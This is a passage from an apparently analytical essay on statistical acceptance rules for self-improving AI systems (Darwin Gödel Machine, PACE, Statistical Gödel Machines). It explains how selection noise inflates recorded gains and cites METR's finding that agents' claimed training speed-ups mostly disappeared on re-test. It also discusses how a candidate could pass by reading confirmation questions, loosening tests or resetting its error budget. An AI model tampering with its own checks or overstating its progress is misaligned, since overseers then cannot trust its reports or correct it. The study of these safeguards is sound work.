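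Chen and colleagues derived the rule by maximizing an approximation to the probability of correct selection, and Li and Gao prove that the algorithm finds the best option in the long run, at the fastest possible exponential rate. Their proof assumes normal scores with known variances and independent errors across options. Rewrites of one instruction violate the independence assumption. A more serious problem is that the rule depends on each candidate's true distance from the best, which has to be estimated. A good candidate that does badly on its first few questions seems far behind, so it gets very few more. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) criticizes the standard rule for ignoring the size of the budget, which matters when the budget is small. For a loop with a few thousand answers per round, sequential halving is probably the safer choice.

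*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under sequential halving each candidate's average score is biased downwards, and that this remains true among the candidates that lose. A candidate with unlucky early scores is dropped before its average can recover, while one with lucky early scores is tested more, which reduces the effect of the luck. A system that estimates the quality of its typical proposal from the scores of rejected candidates would therefore underestimate it. The winner's running score can't be treated as unbiased either, so the winner still needs a fresh test.

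### Stages in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its variants in stages because full tests are expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it for 80 iterations, each producing one new version. They test the versions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python software, in three stages:

1. Every version attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code at all.
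2. Versions that pass attempt 50 more.
3. A version that solves over 40% of the 60 tasks, and ranks in the top two of all versions so far, attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. At that rate, testing all 80 versions on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000, compared with about $22,000 for the whole run.

The last stage adds to the earlier score instead of replacing it, so 30% of the final score comes from tasks already used to choose which versions went forward. If a version's score on the first 60 tasks is 8 points too high, that error alone raises its 200-task score by 2.4 points. The scores are also noisy. For a version that solves half of all such tasks, the standard deviation is about 6.5 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200.

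On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the stages were smaller, and a version that solved more than 40% of 10 tasks moved on to a 50-task subset. On that subset the system improved from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best versions on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain therefore shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5 once the test included tasks that had not guided the search. The full benchmark also contains the 50 tasks, so the gain on the other tasks alone was probably even smaller.

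On Polyglot, a later system, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), evolves agents on only 10 tasks, then tests those that solve more than 40% of them on 50 tasks that the search has never used. This gives an unbiased estimate for any one agent, but the best score among several agents on those 50 tasks would still be somewhat too high.

### A small audit of the whole run

A loop that can't run a confirmation test every round can still check its total progress once. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on questions the loop had never used for selection, and took the difference as their estimate of the run's gain. They measured the error of this estimate against 300 other held-out questions. They used the same 151 runs with 16 selection questions, in which the loop's own record was 10.8 points too high on average and had a typical error of 15.5 points.

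| Audit questions | Extra graded answers | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The search loop grades up to 1,280 answers, and the 64-question audit grades a tenth as many. The audit removes the average bias and cuts the typical error by nearly two thirds. Shrinking the loop's record needs no extra answers and gives the same typical error as a 16-question audit.

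The simple formula reproduces the whole column of errors with a variance of about 0.17 per question, once the uncertainty in the 300 reference questions is included. That variance is near the top of the range for a single rewrite, as expected, since 19 rounds of changes alter more answers than one. Reaching a standard error of 2 points would take about 430 audit questions.

The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so a 64-question audit, with a typical error of 5.7, often can't show whether a particular run made any progress. The audit is more useful for estimating the average gain over many runs. For loops with 256 selection questions, the loop's own record had a smaller typical error than even a 128-question audit (4.7 points compared with 5.1), but the record was 1.8 points too high on average. Averaging over more runs reduces the audit's error towards zero but does not remove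 the record's 1.8-point bias.

Hu and Tang recommend that studies of self-improvement always report a held-out score with its standard error. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate protocol in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They freeze a shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions into one part for choosing and another for scoring.

### What fresh questions cannot fix

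The proof covers only errors that change when the questions change. A candidate that triggers a fault in the timer will probably trigger it again on new tasks, and the confirmation will then show the same false speed-up.

Fresh questions of the same kind also don't measure skills that the benchmark leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues ran their system mainly on the Python exercises in Polyglot, the resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the run on all the languages, but worse on the other languages. A confirmation on unseen Python exercises would have favored the Python-focused agent. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

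Testing on a different benchmark is a broader check. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting version. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Neither agent had been selected on the benchmark used to test it, so selection on that benchmark did not inflate either gain. But the second agent's gain of 4.5 points on SWE-bench is much smaller than the 16.5 points it gained on Polyglot.

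Test questions that seem new can also have appeared before. Hu and Tang separated their question sets by identifier, but later found that the exact text of 12 held-out questions also appeared among the remaining questions. Removing those 12 changed none of the main conclusions. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench tasks were probably in the underlying models' training data. That would be a much larger leak, and choosing different tasks from the benchmark would not fix it.

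A confirmation set is independent of the search only until the loop acts on its results. Hu and Tang tested a rule called select-then-confirm, which chooses the best candidate on one half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. On isolated decisions with 16 new questions each time, the rule avoided the losses of greedy acceptance. Whole runs reused the same 16 questions every round, eight for choosing and eight for confirming, so after a few rounds the second eight were no longer independent of the search. Final scores on the 16 questions were still 10 to 18 points above held-out accuracy, and real gains averaged 1.6 points less than with greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance. The Ladder and Thresholdout make a reused set last longer by limiting what the developer learns from it. The alternative is a new set every round, which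 at 860 questions each would take 86,000 questions over 100 rounds.

This is impractical for long tasks. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of $350 for 60 tasks, confirming a single upgrade by running two versions on 860 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $10,000, nearly half the cost of their entire run. SWE-bench Verified also has only 500 tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 200 of them. The other 300 would be enough to confirm a gain of about 4.5 points if v is 0.1, or 6.4 points if v is 0.2. They are more than enough to check the 30-point improvement reported for the whole run, but too few to confirm one change worth 2 or 3 points.

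## Can acceptance rules keep harmful changes out over many rounds?

Confirming a candidate on fresh questions limits the risk of error in a single decision, but a self-improving system makes many. If it tests 100 worthless candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will adopt about five on average, and the chance that it adopts none is below 1%. Greedy acceptance does much worse, because a worthless candidate can have nearly a 50% chance of outscoring the current system.

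Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose stricter rules that keep false commits rare in simulations and in experiments where the available improvement is either very large or zero. But when Hu and Tang ran strict rules for 20 rounds on small test sets, the systems ended up no better than with greedy acceptance, because the rules also rejected real improvements.

### Betting on disagreements

*PACE* turns each decision into a betting game with an imaginary stake:

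1. The stake starts at 1.
2. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, nothing happens.
3. If only the candidate is right, the stake grows by half. If only the incumbent is right, the stake halves.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the system adopts the candidate and stops testing. If the questions run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

A candidate passes most quickly by winning eight times in a row, which raises the stake from 1 to 25.6. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so a candidate with two losses needs 11 wins to pass.

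The threshold is 20 because the designer tolerates a 5% error rate, or one in 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is at best a fair bet, so the stake can't average more than 1, even if betting stops when it reaches 20. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would make the average more than 1. A candidate no better than the incumbent therefore passes at most 5% of the time.

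This limit holds no matter when the system checks the stake or stops testing, a property statisticians call *anytime-valid*. The betting rule can therefore stop early, and in one experiment it used 18% fewer test answers than greedy acceptance. If a system instead ran an ordinary significance test after every question and stopped at the first significant result, worthless candidates would pass far more than 5% of the time.

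The rule's weakness is that its bets are too large. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so over a long test the stake grows only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. In the running example, the two versions disagree on one question in ten, so a candidate that is truly 2 points better wins only 60% of the disagreements. Its stake tends to shrink towards zero, and the rule adopts the candidate less than half the time, however many questions are available.

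A smaller bet would suit modest improvements. For a candidate that is 2.7 points better, the best bet is about 27% of the stake, and the stake would then reach 20 after about 80 disagreements on average, or 800 questions. But the best bet depends on how much better the candidate is, which the system doesn't know in advance.

### Experiments with the betting rule

*PACE* tests the rule on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that solve school mathematics problems under an editable system prompt. A separate language model proposes one edit per round. Every round uses the same 40 questions to decide whether to adopt the edit. An adopted edit counts as false if accuracy does not rise in an audit on 120 other questions.

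In one set of runs, the models chose their answers partly at random, as deployed models usually do, and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were labelled false in the audit. The betting rule adopted fewer than one change per run. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The middle model lost 3.1 points, well within the variation between runs, and the largest model's accuracy ended where it started.

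The number of adopted changes is stronger evidence than the share labelled false. The audit labels an edit false even if it changes nothing, so many of the edits labelled false were probably harmless. With 120 questions, the audit's standard error is about 3 points if two versions disagree on one question in ten, so it would also mislabel many small improvements. The audit switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so it could miss an edit that only made the random answers more reliable.

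In another set of runs, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by 57 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 74 for the 3-billion one. The betting rule adopted only that removal in all five runs with each model. Greedy acceptance adopted about three changes per run, 30 to 42% of them false. It gained as much as the betting rule with the smaller model and 20 points less with the larger one, though that difference could be chance. An ordinary paired test on the same 40 questions did as well as the betting rule. When the harmful instruction was milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and the betting rule 14.

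These experiments leave out most realistic improvements, which are a few points. A candidate has to get at least eight more questions right than the incumbent before the 40 questions run out, a 20-point lead on the full set. A candidate that is 3 points better will almost never do that.

*PACE* states that its 5% guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so the expected number of false commits can still grow with the length of the run. The proof also assumes that a worthless candidate's wins and losses are like fair coin flips. That assumption can fail when earlier rounds used the same 40 questions to choose the incumbent, and the paper examines the effect of this reuse only through experiments. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee doesn't hold if the system picks the best of several candidates before testing. If a system tests the best of four worthless candidates at the 5% level, the chance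 of a false commit can be as high as 20%.

The paper also tried a correction that limits false commits across the whole run, but at one strict setting it rejected even the planted 57-point improvement. The paper concludes that such corrections are unnecessary. That is a reasonable reading of these runs, but they were short and had only one real improvement to find, so they don't show that errors stay rare over hundreds of rounds.

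### An error budget for the whole run

The idea of an AI that changes itself only when the change is sure to help goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* of 2003. This hypothetical program rewrites its own code only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite is more useful than continuing as before, including continuing to search for proofs. The proof can take uncertainty into account, but in practice it needs a precise model of the system and its environment, which nobody has for a complex learning system.

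Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, replace the proof with a statistical test. The designer sets an error budget δ, the largest acceptable probability that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement. The k-th test may use only part of the budget:

error allowed in test k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget δ of 5%, the first test may pass a worthless candidate 2.5% of the time, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the allowances are added. The total never exceeds δ however many tests are run, so the designer doesn't need to know the number in advance.

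The proof that the whole run stays within the budget has three steps:

1. Before test k, the system fixes the candidate, using anything it has learned so far, and sets aside the allowance for that test.
2. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a valid test passes it with at most the allowed probability, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. The probability of any false commit is therefore at most the sum of the allowances, which is at most δ.

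The tests don't have to be independent of each other. If the objective stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change is a real improvement, so the system never gets worse. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, since a system that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

Every test counts against the budget, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the program must not reset the count. A small first check on other questions doesn't count against the budget, so the system can save its tests for promising candidates.

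A passing result also applies only to the candidate that was tested. If a lower learning rate produces a better model and that model passes, the result justifies adopting the model but doesn't show that the lower learning rate would help in another training run.

Wu and colleagues credit the statistics to a 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues on approving updates to medical prediction software. That paper had already found that a system becomes less able to approve good updates as its budget runs down.

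### What the budget achieved in simulations

Wu and colleagues simulated a program that estimates integrals. Each candidate changes how finely the program divides up the range of the function. The program is scored on the share of 36 tasks it solves to within a given error, so the true gain of every change is known exactly. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. The simplest rule adopted any candidate that did better on eight randomly drawn tasks. The stricter rules used the same check, then tested the promising candidates on up to 1,024 more draws.

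| Rule | Runs with at least one false commit | Tasks solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5% error per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone let a harmful change through in more than three quarters of the runs, but the final score was only about 2 points worse than with confirmation. Harmful changes are often temporary because later proposals can undo them. Confirmation removed these errors but took about eight times as much testing. The error budget gave no benefit over ordinary 5% tests and required slightly more testing. When the simulation required more precise answers, even screening alone let no harmful changes through, and all three rules reached the same final score.

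Another simulation tests the error budget on a mix of candidates. A quarter are clear improvements, a fifth are slight improvements, 30% have no effect and the rest are harmful. The simulation measures progress in arbitrary units, and each test can use up to 512 noisy observations. There are four versions, which differ in the size of the clear improvements, and the table shows two of them.

| Size of clear improvements | Rule | Runs with a false commit | Real improvements adopted per run | Final progress |
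|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% error per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% error per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

The budget cut the share of runs with a false commit from about 4% to 0.15%, but nearly all the false commits it prevented involved changes that had no effect. Ordinary 5% tests let a harmful change through in at most one run in 2,000. In exchange for this small benefit, the system with modest improvements lost about three quarters of its progress.

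Part of that loss comes from the test rather than the budget. The test always bet 20% of the stake, which is slightly too much for an improvement of 0.10. The betting rule in *PACE* has the same fault. A better test would recover only some of the loss. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible test on 512 observations would detect such an improvement 73% of the time at the 5% level, but only 15% of the time at the level the budget allows for the tenth test.

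### How long the tests have to be

Wu and colleagues give a number of questions that is enough for the k-th test to detect a true gain g:

n > (2/g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here α is the error allowed in that test and β is the acceptable chance of missing a real gain. For the running example's 2.7-point gain, with a 5% error budget and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the formula gives about 28,000 questions for the first test and 62,000 for the hundredth.

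These figures are much too high when the two versions usually agree. The formula is based on the highest possible variance in scores, and versions that disagree on one question in ten have only a tenth of that variance. For such versions, the sample-size formula for a single confirmation, with the same allowances, gives about 1,100 questions for the first test and 3,800 for the hundredth. A test that counts only the disagreements, which Wu and colleagues use in their experiment with a learning system, should come close to these lower figures.

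Even so, 100 such tests on fresh questions would use more than 300,000 questions, compared with 86,000 if every test allowed a 5% error rate. If the designer knows there will be exactly 100 tests, dividing the error budget equally among them reduces the total to about 240,000.

If the test can't grow, the budget eventually prevents the system from adopting any more changes. Suppose a system always tests on 16 questions. A worthless candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on all 16 has a one in 65,536 chance of winning them all. From the 57th test on, the allowance is smaller than that, so no result could justify adoption. With the bet from *PACE*, this happens from the sixth test on. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version: if the evidence from each test is limited in strength, the system will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes. For tests of 512 observations, the proof's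 limit is so large that it doesn't help predict when a real system would stop.

A system can also draw its test questions at random from a fixed pool. Wu and colleagues tried this with an image classifier and a pool of 49,968 images. In each round, the system trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, picked the best on separate development images, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from the pool. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but nothing on the pool, so the system rejected it. On 12,804 other images, the adopted model scored 77.4%, up from 65.4%, and the rejected one scored only 0.04 points higher than the adopted one. The procedure works in practice, but two tests can't show how often it makes mistakes, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions.

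Drawing test images at random from the pool keeps the proof valid because the system fixes each candidate before it sees which images the test will use. The guarantee covers accuracy on the pool, not on new images. A system that gradually memorised the pool would pass every test, because its accuracy on the pool would really have risen. The budget therefore controls errors from random sampling but not overfitting from reusing the same images.

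### What the system must not be able to change

The guarantee assumes the system can't tamper with its own test. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code and the budget records in a *protected verification layer*, which no candidate can modify or bypass. Otherwise a candidate could pass by reading the confirmation questions, loosening the test or resetting the count.

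This is a major restriction compared with Schmidhuber's machine, which could also rewrite its own proof search. This system can change its model, training procedure or task code, but a change to the verification layer needs a separate argument for its validity, because a test under the old rules can't be used to approve new ones.

### Gates inside larger agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a similar gate into a larger system that keeps the language model fixed and evolves the software around it. To test a change, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower limit for the gain that is valid at every point in the test. It then subtracts a penalty, because the changed agent will meet different situations in use than in testing. The penalty is a sensitivity factor times the distance between the two versions'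 reward distributions.

That distance is never smaller than the difference between the average rewards, so a real improvement also increases the penalty. If the factor is 0.5, the penalty takes away at least half of the measured gain. If it is 1 or more, no candidate can show a positive gain after the penalty. The rule therefore depends heavily on a number that the designer has to estimate.

The gate also allows a small tolerance, so a candidate that may be slightly worse than the incumbent can still pass. Wu and colleagues warn that losses can build up under such rules, a problem known as *bio-creep* in medical software. With a tolerance of 1 point, a system could adopt 20 passing changes and end up almost 20 points worse.

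Sengupta divides the error budget so that the allowance for the kth test shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/[k ln²(k + 1)]. If the constant in front were one half, an obvious choice, the allowances would add up to 1.69 times the budget, so a nominal 5% limit would really be more than 8%. With the correct constant, the thousandth test has about six times as large an allowance as under the schedule of Wu and colleagues. Because test length depends on the logarithm of the allowance, this shortens the test by only about a tenth.

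Each statistical tool in Sengupta's system has a published proof, but Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved the whole system safe. It remains open whether the tools still work when the agent produces its own candidates and changes its own working conditions. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These experiments don't settle the question, partly because they left out the gate for software changes, which was too slow to include.

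Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, study when safe improvement is possible. According to the summary by Wu and colleagues, they derive guarantees for runs of limited length and separate two reasons why a system stops improving. The proposer may no longer produce better candidates, or the system may have too little test data to confirm the good candidates it already has. Longer tests help only in the second case.

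### Acceptance rules in whole runs

Hu and Tang provide the most careful comparison of acceptance rules over complete runs. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings, with the same selection questions in every round. The table shows each rule's true gain, in points, over the starting instruction with 16 selection questions. The strict test is a paired significance test at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on half the questions and checks it on the other half. The Bayesian rule uses an adoption threshold based on pilot runs.

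| Model and task | Greedy | Strict test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, sorting questions | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| Larger model, sorting questions | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| Small model, bank messages | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| Small model, school mathematics | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes adopted in all 32 runs | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
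| Harmful changes among them | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

None of the three changes adopted under the strict test was harmful, but the test gained 7.4 and 12.3 points less than greedy acceptance on the question-sorting task. With 16 questions, a candidate can pass only if it gets at least five more right than the incumbent, a measured gain of 31 points. The first rewrites on this task were typically 5 to 7 points better, far too little to pass reliably.

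The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (interval −4.3 to +0.1). Most of the loss came from the mathematics task, where the prior was based on a single pilot run. The average loss in the other three settings was 0.9 points. The overall shortfall and the 1.6 points that select-then-confirm lost could both be due to chance, but there is no sign that either rule helped.

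A strict test gives up less improvement when it has more questions. With 64 questions, question-sorting scores for the small model rose 14.6 points under the strict test and 18.5 under greedy acceptance. For the larger model, they rose 13.6 and 19.8 points. On the mathematics task, scores rose 2.7 points under the strict test and fell 1.1 under greedy acceptance.

Hu and Tang tested the published betting rule on single decisions with fresh questions, but not over whole runs. With 16 questions, the rule avoided the average loss of greedy acceptance, mainly because it adopted almost no changes, and it gained only 0.02 points per decision. With 128 questions, it gained 0.43 points, slightly less than greedy acceptance.

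They also tried a variant that adjusts its bet to the results so far, in three exploratory runs per setting. With 16 questions on the sorting task, it adopted no changes and gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, it adopted three changes across the three runs, none of them harmful, and gained 16.0 points, while greedy acceptance adopted 13 changes and gained 17.8 points.

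### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

The experiments in *PACE* and those by Hu and Tang differ most in which improvements were available. When there are none, greedy acceptance can only waste effort or do damage, so a rule that rejects almost everything looks ideal. When the only available improvement is worth 57 points, nearly any test detects it. On the question-sorting task, a run usually contained several useful improvements that were too small for a 16-question test to confirm. Greedy acceptance accepted them, along with some harmful changes, and did better overall.

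Greedy acceptance also adopted far fewer changes in the experiments by Hu and Tang, about two per run, compared with 13 to 21 in the runs without real gains in *PACE*. Randomness in the models' answers probably explains much of this difference. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per question and stored the result, so later candidates had to beat any lucky score, an effect they call lock-in. When every new version is equally good and has one fixed score, a new version beats the best score so far only about four times in 100 rounds.

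The 13 to 21 changes per run are hard to explain unless the incumbent answered the questions again each round. An incumbent that scored well by luck then loses its advantage in the next round, and an equally good candidate has nearly an even chance of replacing it. Deployed systems whose answers vary randomly would behave the same way if they rescored both versions each round.

Greedy acceptance is less certain to lower accuracy than to keep making changes. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on bank messages, it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points with 16 questions. The loss nearly disappeared in the preregistered runs, so the earlier result may have been chance.

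A strict rule is therefore most useful late in a run, when good proposals are rare, provided the tests are long enough to detect the remaining improvements. Early in a run, when most proposals help, the same rule mainly delays progress. A system could start with a lenient rule and tighten it as its proposals get worse. However, Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian rule that switched to a stricter prior after the first round, and it did not beat greedy acceptance.

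The case for strict acceptance is stronger when a false commit can also damage the system's ability to propose new changes. Neither set of experiments included this risk.

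## How much does the curse slow repeated self-improvement?

The optimizer's curse has two effects on a system that keeps upgrading itself. It makes the system's records overstate its progress, which a single test on unused questions can correct. It also slows real progress, because the system must spend computing power on telling good changes from lucky ones. Hu and Tang measured the first effect carefully, but they say they make no claims about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Most of what follows about the second effect is therefore inferred from the normal model.

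### Recorded progress and real progress

A self-improvement loop can appear to accelerate without improving at all. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and each round uses 100 new questions with the running example's noise. If the number of candidates grows tenfold per round, from 10 to 10,000 over four rounds, the winners' recorded gains average about 5, 8, 10 and 12 points. Anyone who used these gains to measure how strongly AI speeds up AI research would conclude that the effect was growing.

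Real loops come closest to this when they start from something already good. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, an instruction optimized in one of its own earlier runs and let it continue for 20 rounds. They also restarted GEPA, the instruction optimizer, from its own best program. The table shows the average gains in points.

| System and task | Recorded, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Recorded, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
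|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, sorting questions | +12.5 | −2.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| Loop, bank messages | +14.1 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +1.8 |
| GEPA, sorting questions | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

With 16 questions, every record is far too high. But the GEPA runs with the least accurate records made at least as much real progress as those with accurate records, because the short tests let them try many more versions. A large overstatement is therefore poor evidence of a large slowdown. In the loop, however, the longer test led to more real progress, though the results average only four runs per setting and the difference could be chance.

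METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found the same kind of overstatement in AI research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Agents built on six different models each tried to speed up a training program that took about 86 seconds, spending up to $10,000 over five days. They could time their versions as often as they liked, and METR told them to confirm promising ones with eight runs. Every agent recorded progress. METR then re-ran each supposed improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept one of about 1%.

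### The case for a weak brake

If the estimation errors are not heavy-tailed, the AI overestimates the chosen upgrade's gain by an amount that grows only about as fast as √(log K), where K is the number of candidates, and a wider search also finds truly better upgrades.

Noise also reduces the real gain modestly if the system divides its testing budget well. In the running example, with the best split of 10,000 graded answers, the winner's true gain averages 3.1 points. A perfect test of the same candidates would raise it to 4.0, so the system loses slightly less than a quarter of the gain to noise.

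Confirming the winner also takes much less computing than the search, and the extra tests can run in parallel, so they require extra computing power more than extra time. In METR's experiment, 40 repeats of an 86-second training run take about an hour on one eight-GPU machine, compared with five days for the search.

A system also doesn't have to confirm every change. If the average winner is truly better than the current version, the system can adopt winners without confirming each one, test the accumulated result every ten rounds, and go back to the version it had before those rounds if the test fails. Losing ten rounds of changes now and then matters little if most batches pass.

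### When the remaining improvements are small

These arguments depend on the candidates differing enough for a test to rank them. As a system uses up its easy improvements, the remaining ones are probably smaller. The table shows the effect of shrinking the proposal spread in the normal model while the budget stays at 10,000 answers per round. Each row uses the best number of candidates for that spread, and the average proposal is as good as the incumbent.

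| Proposal spread (points) | Best number of candidates | Questions each | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 360 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 13 | 770 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1,250 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 1,670 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Cutting the spread from 2 points to 0.5 reduces the true gain ninefold. Even with noise-free tests, and therefore no optimizer's curse, the gain would fall fourfold because every candidate's true gain would be a quarter as large. Noise causes the remaining factor of about 2.2 by making each ranking less reliable and forcing the system to try fewer candidates so that it can test each one longer.

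To keep the loss to a factor of four, the system must also cut the noise to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many questions per candidate. Testing 28 candidates then takes 160,000 graded answers instead of 10,000, for a gain of about 0.8 points.

The measured gains understate the slowdown. Between the first and last rows, the measured gain falls fivefold, while the true gain falls more than thirtyfold. A developer who watched only the measured gains would think improvement was slowing gradually when it had nearly stopped.

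Smaller gains also take many more questions to confirm. A true gain of 3.1 points needs about 640 fresh questions for an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level. A gain of 0.35 points needs about 50,000, or 100,000 graded answers for the two versions, which is ten times as many as the search that found the change. Testing ten rounds of changes together takes only about 500 questions, because their combined gain is 3.5 points. But the combined test can't show which changes to remove, and in this model more than one in five of the selected changes is harmful.

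Grouping changes works only if the average winner helps. With a spread of 0.5 points, the average winner stops helping once the average proposal is 0.35 points worse than the incumbent. After the first round, the average rewrite in Hu and Tang's settings was between 0.2 and 13.5 points worse than the incumbent, though the spreads there were also larger than 0.5 points.

The evidence that the spread shrinks is mixed. In Hu and Tang's pilots, the spread in later rounds was about as large as in the first round, but much of it came from seriously harmful rewrites, and the share of clearly helpful ones fell sharply. The restarts from a good instruction are closer to the situation in the table. On the bank messages, 45% of the new rewrites beat the incumbent, but only 5% beat it by more than 2 points. A bell curve with those proportions has a spread of about 1.3 points, and some of that is measurement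 error. I take this as weak support for the calculation, since it comes from one task and a bell curve may not fit.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to expect shrinking gains from AI agents in particular. They compare an agent to a robot that picks low apples quickly and can't reach the high ones, while a human can reach them all. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the spending on humans (H) or agents (A), and r the rate at which each finds apples. Then

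apples remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Spending on agents reduces only the first term. A second run of the same agent therefore yields much less progress than the first, and further progress requires human work or a better agent. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to bring a jump in progress followed by a plateau.

Their model has no measurement noise. If the apples within reach also differ in size and the agent picks the largest first, noise would stop it before it picked them all. Progress would then plateau earlier, though the record would still show small gains.

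A better proposer can reduce the slowdown for a while. When Hu and Tang had a 14-billion-parameter model write instructions for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, gains on the question-sorting task were 26 to 33 points, compared with 14 to 24 when the small model wrote its own. Even with stronger proposers, most rewrites after the first were harmful. In a self-improving system, whether the slowdown persists depends partly on how quickly each generation makes the next one a better proposer.

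### Scarce tests for long tasks

The normal model assumes that the system can always get more test questions. That is roughly true for short questions, but tests of long, difficult work are scarce. METR said in May 2026 that only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If a system passes about half of such tasks, its success rate measured on five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

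The problem began with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post criticizing how people used METR's results, points out that the leading models of 2025 were in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could tune its models to them, even by accident.

New long tasks take a lot of expert time to make. If an expert completed each 16-hour task once to check that it was possible, the 860 tasks needed to confirm a 2.7-point gain would take about seven years of full-time work. Developers could use shorter tasks instead, but then the loop would select for success on short tasks, and testing on new short tasks can't show whether the gain carries over to long ones.

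The cost of testing also varies across AI research. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they see the effect of a change to a frontier model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. METR expects improvements to later training, prompting and the efficiency of running a model to be cheaper to check. Developers can also test some expensive changes more cheaply, for example with a small trial run.

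Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) describes the extreme case in which the quality of each idea is an independent random draw. Intelligence would then not help to choose among ideas, and progress would depend entirely on the capacity to test them. AI helps to the extent that ideas have structure it can learn. In the normal model, a system that understood this structure would have a higher proposal mean and would need less luck and less testing.

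### How developers check changes that AI proposes

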